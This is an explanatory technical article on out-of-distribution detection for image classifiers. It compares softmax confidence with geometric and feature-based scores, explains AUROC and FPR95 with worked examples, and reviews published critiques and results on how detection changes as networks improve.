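# Softmax confidence and geometric out-of-distribution detectors as networks improve

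## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort each picture into one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a fox as a cat or a dog because those are its only outputs. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the premise behind such a model the closed set assumption, which is that no classes exist in the world except those in the training set.

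Deployed systems soon receive inputs that break that assumption. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a food classifier that receives selfies and a self-driving car that meets a scene unlike any in its training data. A detector should flag these inputs so that the classifier can reject the selfie and the car can warn the driver and hand over control. Researchers in the neighbouring field of open-set recognition work on the same problem, but they usually test their methods by holding back some classes of a single dataset, while out-of-distribution researchers train on one dataset and take the unfamiliar inputs from others.

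### From an input to a confidence

Many detectors use only numbers that the classifier computes anyway, so its parts need names. The encoder, meaning every layer except the last, turns an input x into a list of d numbers called the feature vector:

h = g(x)

A final linear layer turns the features into K numbers, one for each class:

z = Wh + b

Here W is a table of learned weights with K rows and d columns, and b is a list of K learned offsets. The entries of z are the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, where the sum runs over all K classes:

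pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities add up to 1 whether the input is a cat or a fox, and there is no separate probability for "none of these".

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities, 0.67 in the example. Papers usually call it MSP, for maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a score for finding both inputs that a classifier gets wrong and inputs from outside its training distribution. They tested it on images, text and speech. The score was appealing partly because any classifier with a softmax output already produces it.

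But they warned that the softmax probability has "a poor direct correspondence to confidence". When they fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Real digits that the classifier misread averaged 86%. Part of the reason is that the exponential in softmax turns small gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. They therefore made only a relative claim for MSP, that familiar, correctly classified inputs tend to score higher than the others.

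### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. This definition leaves open which differences matter. Semantic shift occurs when a new class appears, and covariate shift occurs when the classes stay the same but the conditions change. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. Its example of semantic shift is a bicycle in front of a system that has no bicycle class, and its example of covariate shift is a system used at night, when the objects are familiar but performance may well drop.

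Researchers disagree on whether the second case is OOD. Valdenegro-Toro defines the term broadly. For his cat-and-dog classifier, foxes and houses are OOD, and so are cats and dogs of breeds missing from the training set. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in the benchmark suite *OpenOOD v1.5*, use the label to decide, so a blurry picture of a dog counts as ID because the classifier should still call it a dog. A detector that flags this picture is correct under the broad definition but raises a false alarm under the narrow one. When Zhang and colleagues added such altered images to the ID side of their tests, all current methods had serious difficulty.

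Yang and colleagues offer a more practical rule, which counts an input as OOD if the model cannot or should not generalise to it. For most image classifiers that means images of new classes, and mainstream research uses this definition. A medical image classifier may need a stricter one that rejects any scan that deviates from the training data, even if the disease is one the classifier was trained to recognise. Anyone who buys or builds a detector has to decide first which definition they need, since published scores mostly measure the detection of new classes.

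OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training classes. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) credit this distinction to Winkens and colleagues (2020) and illustrate it in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* with a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that include mammals, trees and vehicles. Photographs from CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten different classes such as deer and trucks, are near-OOD for that network, while pictures of house numbers are far-OOD.

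Papers draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD differently. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the suite, reserves "near" for datasets with only semantic shift and calls a dataset "far" when its images also look obviously different in style. By that rule Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, is near-OOD for a digit classifier because the two datasets have similar backgrounds. Valdenegro-Toro lists the same pair as far-OOD. For ImageNet, the large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found the classes too diverse to sort other datasets by meaning, so they grouped them by how well existing detectors performed on them. Their "far" label therefore partly reflects how easy a dataset was for the detectors of 2023. Near-OOD figures from different papers are comparable only if the datasets match.

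### A score and a threshold

Practitioners rarely detect OOD inputs by training a second classifier on collected OOD examples. Valdenegro-Toro explains that such a classifier learns the particular examples it saw and fails on other kinds, which are unlimited in number. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *GradPCA* that no detector is best against every possible OOD distribution, so they restate the goal as finding the region of inputs where ID data can occur and flagging whatever falls outside it.

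Many detectors therefore leave the trained network alone and add two things to it. One is a score S(x), a single number for each input. The other is a threshold λ. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, write the rule this way:

accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ, and flag it as OOD otherwise

For softmax confidence, the score S(x) is the largest pₖ. Some authors reverse the sign so that OOD inputs score higher. An operator can set the threshold without OOD examples, for example by choosing it so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass.

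Scores fall into two broad families. Behaviour-based scores, which include softmax confidence, measure signs of unusual model behaviour, such as low confidence or odd activations. Geometric scores measure how far an input lies from the region or subspace that the training data occupy, usually in the network's feature space. Seleznova and colleagues call these families abnormality-based and regularity-based, respectively.

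### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, where a higher score means more familiar. For example, suppose a detector gives three ID inputs scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs scores of 0.7 and 0.5. There are six pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The ID input scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores would give 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

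The name AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from an equivalent calculation. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold falls from above 0.9. It rises to 2/3 before the first OOD input is accepted at 0.7. It reaches 1 at 0.6, and the second OOD input is accepted at 0.5. The area under the curve is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1, which is again 5/6.

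The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the ID scores were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96 and the OOD scores were 0.97 and 0.95, the AUROC would still be 5/6, although the classifier would appear nearly certain about every input. Hendrycks and Gimpel could therefore recommend MSP for detection even though they distrusted it as a probability. Their digit classifier gave noise images an average confidence of 91%, but MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because most real digits scored even higher. Google's teaching page *ROC and AUC* lists this insensitivity to scale as an advantage of the measure. It is also a limitation for the operator of a monitor, because the AUROC does not indicate where to set the threshold.

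FPR95 evaluates a detector at a single threshold. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only three ID inputs, the detector must accept all three to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.6. The detector then accepts the OOD input at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.5, so FPR95 is 50%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. If the ID input at 0.6 had scored 0.4 instead, AUROC would fall from 83% to 67%, while FPR95 would rise from 50% to 100%.

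A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. Liang and colleagues ran MSP on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using cropped images from another dataset, TinyImageNet, as the OOD inputs. AUROC was 95.3%, but FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning that MSP accepted more than a third of the OOD images as in-distribution. Their own method, ODIN, rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing the softmax confidence. It achieved an AUROC of 99.1% and an FPR95 of 4.3%. The comparison favors ODIN somewhat, because they tuned its settings on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, and a deployed detector would not have such images. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues keep separate OOD classes for tuning.

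FPR95 also has two incompatible definitions. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as the positive class, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the five-input example, catching both OOD inputs means rejecting everything up to 0.7, including one of the three ID inputs. The same detector then has an FPR95 of 33% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under either choice of positive class, because reversing both the labels and the scores doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly. From here on, FPR95 follows Liang and colleagues' definition.

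Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in practice, which is partly why Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve.

### Better networks and worse detection

By these measures, some tests are much harder than others. Fort and colleagues report that the best AUROC before their work was close to 99% for CIFAR-100 against house numbers but only about 85% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. They raised the second figure to 96% by using a geometric score on a network first trained on a much larger image collection. Strong networks still do badly on harder tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a benchmark built from ImageNet's validation set and tests 21 detectors on it. EVA02-L-448, the network with the best results on other datasets, has an average FPR95 of 21.2% on those datasets and 65.0% on the new benchmark. No pairing of network and detector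 gets below 64.4% on the new benchmark.

Even when two datasets are easy to tell apart, their scores overlap somewhat. Valdenegro-Toro trained a digit classifier, tested it on Fashion-MNIST and scored each picture by how evenly the predicted probabilities were spread across the classes. The AUROC was 0.97. Some items of clothing received confident predictions and some malformed digits received uncertain ones, so no threshold could separate the two sets completely.

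Krumpl and colleagues tested whether OOD detection improves automatically as classifiers become more accurate, which they describe as a widely held assumption. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the standard model, which classifies 76.19% of test images correctly. Above that level, average AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.08, but the decline was pronounced for some detectors and absent for others.

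Seleznova and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, some pretrained on a large general dataset and some not, and found a sharper difference between the two kinds of score. Behaviour-based scores often did worse with pretrained features, while geometric scores improved. A team that switches to a better network but keeps its old confidence threshold may therefore miss more out-of-distribution inputs.

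## Deciding whether the alarm is for errors or for unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using softmax confidence to detect both a classifier's mistakes and inputs from outside its training distribution. These uses overlap, because a classifier is always wrong about an object whose class is not among its labels. But it also makes mistakes on familiar inputs, and it can respond to an unfamiliar input just as it responds to familiar ones.

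| | Ordinary model response | Unusual model response |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A clear photograph of a cat, confidently labelled "cat" | A photograph of a cat and a dog together, with the probability split evenly |
| **Unfamiliar input** | An airplane, confidently labelled "dog" | A fox, with the probability split evenly |

A behaviour-based score raises an alarm in the right-hand column, while an ideal novelty detector would raise one in the bottom row. The two agree about the clear cat and the fox, and disagree about the other two pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the airplane example, pointing out that a network trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals.

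Neither low softmax confidence nor an alarm from a geometric detector is the same as a wrong answer. A classifier can confidently mistake an ordinary cat for a dog without setting off either alarm.

### How closely each score tracks errors

Krumpl and colleagues measured how much detecting errors differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs in their 56 ResNet-50 networks. They divided the ID test images into those each network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then computed three AUROCs. One compares the correctly classified ID images with the misclassified ones, which is misclassification detection. The other two compare OOD images with each group of ID images separately.

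They highlighted three scores: softmax confidence (MSP), a nearest-neighbour score and GRAM. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an input's features lie from the closest training features. GRAM is named after the Gram matrix, a table of products between pairs of activation channels. It computes such higher-order statistics in layers from shallow to deep and measures how far they depart from the values that training images produce.

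| Score | Right vs wrong ID answers | Correctly classified ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

The three scores are within two points of each other at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones, and MSP is narrowly the best. MSP drops by 23 points when the familiar images are misclassified, because wrong answers tend to have low confidence and so score in the same range as unfamiliar images. GRAM has no such drop, but it is useless for finding errors, where it scores around the 50% expected by chance. Nearest neighbours fall between MSP and GRAM both in the size of the drop and in finding errors.

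The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the last two columns. If a is the classifier's accuracy, a random ID image is correctly classified with probability a, so

AUROC(all ID) = a × AUROC(correct ID) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified ID)

At the standard network's accuracy of about 76%, the formula gives an overall AUROC of roughly 85% for MSP, 88% for nearest neighbours and 90% for GRAM. MSP drops from first to last because the network misclassifies about a quarter of the ID images, and MSP separates those poorly from OOD images. The formula also implies that MSP's overall AUROC would rise with accuracy even if the scores within each group stayed the same, but in these 56 networks, accuracy gains beyond the standard model did not improve detection on average.

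These numbers are averages over four categories of OOD images, including handwritten digits and synthetic test patterns, so we can infer little from them about near-OOD inputs. The size of the gap between the last two columns also depends on how the network was trained, as well as on the score. The gap nearly disappeared for every detector in networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, which blend or splice training images together.

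Many low-confidence alarms will come from familiar images that are hard for the network to classify, so an operator who assumes each one signals a new kind of object will often be wrong.

### The argument that classifiers measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion. They argue that using a classifier trained only on ID classes to detect OOD inputs is misconceived, and that better scoring rules will not fix it. They give different arguments against logit-based and feature-based scores.

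Logit scores, including MSP, measure uncertainty about which known class is correct. Li and colleagues call this label uncertainty and distinguish it from uncertainty about whether the input is ID at all. An image can have high label uncertainty even when it is clearly ID. For example, many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues ran five networks on the photographs that human annotators had marked as having more than one valid label, and average uncertainty was much higher on these than on other ID images. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000, was only about 60%. This result shows that ambiguous ID images are one source of false alarms, but it does not measure how well logit scores perform in general, because Li and colleagues chose these images for their ambiguity.

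The airplane in the table is an example of the reverse failure. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a very small network, to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. This failure is easy to produce in a tiny network with two classes, but larger networks failed too. On the "striped" category of Textures, a collection of surface patterns, every logit score tested on ImageNet networks performed at about chance level.

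MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5% across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets. Larger networks had lower error rates, but the rates were still high. On ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 was 83.2% for ResNet-18 and 56.2% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a far larger network pretrained on internet-scale data.

Their language experiment is less convincing. They used BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, FPR95 was at least 95%, so the scores did not separate the two datasets at all. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, and under the narrow definition of OOD, a model that still judges the captions correctly should accept them. QNLI, which pairs questions with Wikipedia text, is a fairer test of novelty. FPR95 on QNLI was between 82.6% and 88.4% in the detailed results but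 above 92% in the main text.

Feature scores measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training. The first problem is that training on known classes may not produce the features that would reveal a new one. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the OOD class. The network could learn to separate cats from trucks without learning features that separate cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the nearest class mean relative to the spread of the training features, had an AUROC of 53.7% for detecting the dogs.

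The second problem arises even when the useful features exist. A distance adds up differences along every direction in feature space, and most of those directions may be unrelated to what makes an input unfamiliar. To measure how much this hurts detection, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to ID and OOD features together. They then kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. On four ImageNet networks, the AUROC rose by more than ten points on average.

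This improvement requires having the OOD images in advance. The 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD also made the same distance worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist (plant and animal photographs). Two existing methods are designed to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone. On vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), they gave negligible gains or made detection worse.

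### Remedies that leave the question unchanged

One popular way to make a classifier's uncertainty a better guide to novelty is to measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, for example by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty vanishes with unlimited ID data, even though OOD inputs still exist. They tested this on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that had fixed features and a Bayesian final layer (one that keeps a distribution over its weights). As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary single classifier.

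The argument is sound for that final layer, since enough data can determine its weights, but it is weaker for a whole deep network. Two networks can agree on every ID input and still disagree on OOD inputs, so some of that disagreement could remain with any amount of ID data.

Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to give near-uniform probabilities on a collection of outlier images. When Li and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, detection of new classes improved on most test sets, though not on MNIST digits. But this training can also lower the network's confidence on images it should recognise. In the same experiment, accuracy on altered or restyled images of the ten known classes fell by more than 10%.

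A designer can also add an explicit "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This approach addresses novelty directly, but only for inputs that resemble the designer's examples of "anything else".

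### Whether the error is irreducible

Li and colleagues say that part of the detection error is irreducible, meaning that no feature-based method can remove it. One version of the claim is certainly true. If an ID input and an OOD input produce the same feature vector h, every score computed from h is the same for both. That includes every logit score, because the logits are Wh + b. More generally, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio

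r(h) = p(h | ID) / p(h | OOD)

and wherever the two distributions of features overlap, even this score will make mistakes. This is a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

To estimate the size of the overlap, Li and colleagues trained a classifier, which they call an Oracle, on labelled ID and OOD features to tell them apart. They tested it on held-out features and treated one minus its AUROC as irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still more than 5% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2.

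However, the Oracle is linear. It ranks inputs by a weighted sum of their features, which is the best score only for some arrangements of the data. Suppose there is a single feature, the two ID classes are at −1 and +1, and all OOD inputs are at 0. Any linear score puts one ID class above the OOD inputs and the other below, so its AUROC is 50%. The distance to the nearest class mean is 0 for every ID input and 1 for every OOD input, so its AUROC is 100%. This distance is an ordinary geometric score that uses no OOD data, yet it beats the Oracle. One minus the Oracle's AUROC is therefore only an upper limit on the irreducible error, which could be much lower.

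In practice, the best of six existing scores stayed below the Oracle on ImageNet-OOD for all the networks in the scaling comparison. The Oracle also has an advantage because linear separation is easier with hundreds or thousands of features than with one. It is therefore a reasonable benchmark for current methods, though not a proven upper limit for future ones.

The claim also covers only the last hidden layer of a given network. GRAM reads earlier layers, which may still hold information that the last layer has discarded. A differently trained network will have a different overlap, and Li and colleagues found that the overlap shrinks slowly with larger models and more data. Their cat and dog example shows the overlap only in a plot of the two leading directions, which cannot rule out a separation along another direction.

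Ordinary classifier training does not guarantee that new classes will look unusual in either the logits or the features. For anyone building a monitor, this has to be tested for each network and each kind of novelty. Krumpl and colleagues measured AUROCs near 90%, which shows that new classes often do look unusual.

### No detector is best for every kind of novelty

To address the right question, a detector would have to estimate the probability that an input is OOD. Li and colleagues note that, by Bayes' rule, this probability depends on how likely the input is under the OOD distribution relative to the ID distribution. The operator of a monitor has data only from the ID distribution.

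They give a simple example. ID inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred at 0, and OOD inputs are drawn from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. One detector models the ID data perfectly and flags numbers far from 0. Its AUROC is 85.5%. Another treats larger numbers as more suspicious. It is a poor model of the ID data, but its AUROC is 92.1%.

The second detector has the higher AUROC only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right. If they were centred at −2, its AUROC would be 7.9%, far worse than guessing, while the first detector's would still be 85.5%.

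The example illustrates why Seleznova and colleagues do not look for a detector that is best against every OOD distribution. They look instead for the support of the ID distribution, the inputs where ID data have a density above zero. An input outside the support is guaranteed to be OOD, whatever the OOD distribution is.

They also prove a condition under which a detector can guarantee that a single input is OOD. Let h now be any map from inputs to feature vectors, and average the matrix h(x)h(x)ᵀ over the ID distribution. The range of the averaged matrix is the subspace that contains the ID features. If h is continuous at x and h(x) has any component outside that subspace, then x is OOD. This holds because if x were a possible ID input, its close neighbours would be too, and by continuity their features would also have components outside the subspace. The range would then have to include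 the direction of h(x), contradicting the assumption that h(x) has a component outside it.

The test can certify that an input is OOD but not that it is ID, because the features of an OOD input can also lie inside the subspace. If the ID features fill the whole feature space, the test never flags anything.

Under the support view, a detector can be certain about impossible inputs, but it misses those that are merely improbable. In the bell-curve example, both distributions give every number some density, so the support is the entire line and a detector that flags only inputs outside it never raises an alarm. Yet a number like 4 is about 400 times more likely to be OOD than ID if both kinds are equally common. In practice, a detector also has to estimate the boundary of the support from a finite sample and choose a threshold, which brings back some of the judgement that the definition removed.

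The support also doesn't determine which inputs the model can handle. Seleznova and colleagues defend their definition partly by arguing that an input is effectively ID only if the model can classify it correctly, but that is a different criterion. A misclassified test image is inside the support, and a sketch of a cat may lie outside the support of a set of photographs even though the model labels it correctly.

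### Rejecting whatever the model gets wrong

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, adopt that other criterion outright. They argue that the purpose of a monitor is to stop wrong predictions, so it should reject an input exactly when the deployed classifier gets it wrong. If f(x) is the classifier's answer and y is the true class, then

accept x if f(x) = y, and reject it if f(x) ≠ y

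The monitor should reject every object of a new class, because none of the classifier's available answers is right. It should also reject ID images that the classifier gets wrong. For familiar classes under changed conditions, the decision depends on whether the model still classifies them correctly. Averly and Chao call this a model-specific view, and it removes the dispute over whether a blurry dog counts as OOD. If the classifier still recognises the dog, the monitor should let the image through.

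Their main evidence comes from a monitor meant to reject all shifted images. They tested networks on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles, and set the MSP threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of the restyled images correctly, and MSP accepted 71.6% of them. CLIP-ResNet50, a network of the same type trained to match pictures with captions, classified 60.6% correctly, and MSP accepted 92.3%. Judged on rejecting all shifted images, the monitor got worse because the classifier improved. Most of the extra acceptances would be reasonable if they were images that CLIP-ResNet50 classifies correctly, but the acceptance rate combines correct and incorrect classifications, so it can't confirm this.

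Averly and Chao then compared five scores on each kind of mistake separately. MSP was the best at rejecting misclassified ID images for every network they tried, and generally the best at sorting right from wrong answers on shifted images. No score was consistently best on new classes. These results fit Krumpl and colleagues' finding that MSP was far better than the other two scores at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the comparison left out nearest neighbours and GRAM, the two scores that coped best with misclassified images in that study.

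The choice of goal also changes the threshold. Suppose a classifier gets 76 of 100 ID images right. A monitor that must accept 95 of the 100 has to accept at least 19 of the 24 errors. A monitor that must accept 95% of the correctly classified images has to accept only about 72 of the 76, so it can set a higher threshold. Averly and Chao made this change on a ResNet-50 and averaged the results over eight datasets of new classes. The share of OOD images accepted fell for all five scores, and it fell the most for MSP, which then matched the more advanced methods. MSP's reputation as a weak detector thus comes partly from a rule that makes it accept the classifier's errors.

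MSP still fails on the airplane picture under the model-specific view. "Dog" is a wrong answer, so the monitor should reject the picture, but a monitor based on confidence will accept it. Even a team that cares only about errors may therefore need some measure of novelty to catch confident errors.

Correctness is also the wrong target for some uses. A hospital may want to know that its scanner has changed even if the classifier's answers are still right, because accuracy measured on the old scanner doesn't establish the classifier's accuracy on the new one. When a monitor is meant to catch errors, replacing the classifier changes which inputs the monitor should reject, so monitors attached to different networks have different tasks even on the same images.

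The choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person will label each rejected input, a familiar image that is hard to classify is worth rejecting, and the model-specific target with MSP is a sensible starting point. If an alarm triggers an investigation or a new round of data collection, rejecting that image is a false alarm, and a score that ignores correctness, such as GRAM, will waste less of the team's time. A monitor that has to serve both purposes can run one score of each kind.

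## What softmax confidence responds to

Softmax confidence depends only on how far the largest logit, z_max, stands above the others. Dividing the softmax formula through by exp(z_max) gives

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_max − zⱼ)))

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes. Each of these rival classes adds a term to the denominator, and the term shrinks rapidly as the rival falls further behind. Confidence is high when every rival is far behind, and a single close rival is enough to bring it down.

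Suppose a three-class network produces the logits (10, 8, 8) for one input and (4, 2, 2) for another. The rivals trail by 2 in both cases, so MSP is 1/(1 + 2e⁻²), or 0.787, for both. Yet every logit of the first input is 6 higher. The log-sum-exp of the logits, log Σ exp(zₖ), does register the difference. It is 10.24 for the first input and 4.24 for the second, and it serves as a detection score in its own right, known as the energy score. The two scores are related by

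log MSP = z_max − log Σ exp(zₖ)

Adding 6 to every logit raises both terms on the right by 6, so the change cancels.

Doubling the second set of logits to (8, 4, 4) leaves their ratios unchanged but widens the gap between the largest logit and the other two from 2 to 4, and MSP rises to 0.965. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change MSP.

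A longer feature vector has the same effect as this doubling. Leaving out the offsets b, each logit is

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos θₖ

where wₖ is the row of weights for class k, the bars denote length, and θₖ is the angle between the weights and the features. If the weight rows have similar lengths, the angles decide which class wins. The length of h multiplies all the logits alike, so it changes the confidence without changing the answer.

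Tian, Yung and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* that ordinary training makes feature vectors longer. Once a network classifies most training images correctly, lengthening their feature vectors is an easy way to reduce the loss further. The network then produces long vectors for almost every input, and their length no longer reflects how hard the input is. In the CIFAR-10 results the paper cites, corrupting the test images cut accuracy from 96.0% to 72.9% and widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.3 to 15.3 points. The corrupted images still show familiar classes, though, so these results may not carry over to images of new classes.

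### Overconfidence and overlap

High confidence on unfamiliar inputs, a common criticism of MSP, does not by itself make a detector poor, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With two classes, for example, doubling every logit raises the confidence of all inputs without changing their order. Detection gets worse only when the ID and OOD scores overlap more.

Rounding is a small exception, because a computer that stores the MSP of many inputs as exactly 1 loses their order. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that this lowered AUROC by 0.3 points in one set of networks and had no effect in another. Dividing the logits by 10 before applying softmax prevents the problem.

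With three or more classes, however, rescaling the logits can change the order of the inputs. Compare (10, 9, 0) with the earlier (10, 8, 8):

| Logits | MSP | MSP after dividing the logits by 10 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9, 0) | 0.731 | 0.440 | 5.5 |
| (10, 8, 8) | 0.787 | 0.379 | 2 |

At the original scale, the closest rival dominates the sum, so the first input gets the lower score. After the division, all the rivals contribute almost equally to the sum, so the average gap determines the order, which reverses.

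Liang and colleagues found a similar contrast in real images. A dog photograph produced a high logit for "dog", one nearly as high for "cat", and much lower ones for vehicles. An OOD image produced one large logit and a cluster of similar smaller ones. ID images generally had larger average gaps between the largest logit and the others, and where the averages were equal, their gaps were more uneven. Without rescaling, uneven gaps lower MSP, so ID images that resemble another class score lower. Dividing the logits by a large number, called the temperature, removes this effect, and the benefit levels off at temperatures above about 100.

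Longer feature vectors tend to produce larger logits. As the logits grow, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends more on the class with the second-largest logit and less on the remaining classes. Training that lengthens the features can therefore change detection as well as confidence, and the effect depends on which images have a second class scoring close to the first.

### Far from the training data

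Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that softmax confidence can approach 100% on inputs that look nothing like the training set. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged.

For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, such a network is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, and they divide the input space into finitely many convex regions. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on the logits are αVx + a, for a fixed table V and a fixed list a. If vₖ is the row of V for class k, the gap between the leading class k and a rival l is

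α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ)

The first term grows with α, so every gap grows without limit and MSP tends to 1. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the lead, which almost never happens unless V has identical rows.

Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only makes this happen farther from the data. The maximum logit and the energy score don't help either, because both also grow without limit whenever the leading vₖ·x is positive. The problem depends on the architecture. In a radial basis function network, which computes its logits from the input's closeness to stored training points, the logits approach zero far from the data and each class gets a probability of about 1/K.

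Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for an MNIST network. Pixel values have a fixed range, so most of these inputs are not valid images, and the theorem does not strictly apply to image classifiers. But when they brought the values back into range, each of their four ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the inputs.

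Photographs are less extreme inputs. The same CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on house numbers, and its AUROC for separating the two was 85%. Hein and colleagues then retrained it to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The AUROC rose from 83% to 100% for noise and from 85% to 98% for house numbers, but stayed at about 85% for CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the training set. Runaway confidence therefore explains little of why near-OOD inputs are hard to detect.

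### Why softmax confidence works moderately well

Pearce and colleagues point out that MSP usually has an AUROC between 75% and 99%, compared with the about 50% it would have if confidence were unrelated to novelty. They also note that methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They attribute MSP's performance to two tendencies of ordinary training.

Softmax confidence depends partly on the arrangement of the decision boundaries, the surfaces in feature space where two classes tie. Roughly speaking, if the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, MSP flags an OOD input only when it is closer to a boundary than almost all ID inputs are. Training tends to give the classes weight vectors of similar length, spread evenly in all directions, with each class's features gathered around its own vector. This leaves a large low-confidence region between the classes.

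Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement matters by freezing the final-layer weights of a small network in several configurations and training the rest of the network on three MNIST digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the evenly spread weights and weights left free to train gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from pictures of clothing.

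The other tendency is filtering, in which a deep network learns to extract what distinguishes its training classes and discard the rest. An unfamiliar image therefore usually produces weaker features, in unusual combinations. Pearce and colleagues fed more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a network trained on tiny digits. The patterns that received the highest confidence all contained traces of digits.

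They combine the two tendencies in an approximate formula. It assumes evenly spread weight vectors and equal logits for all the rivals, and with weight vectors of length 1 it reads

MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h‖(cos θ + 1/(K − 1))))

where θ is the angle between the features and the winning class's weights. With ten classes, a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.9, confidence is 0.95. Halving the length lowers it to 0.58, and reducing the cosine to 0.4 instead lowers it to 0.59. Weak features and oddly combined features can therefore produce the same alarm.

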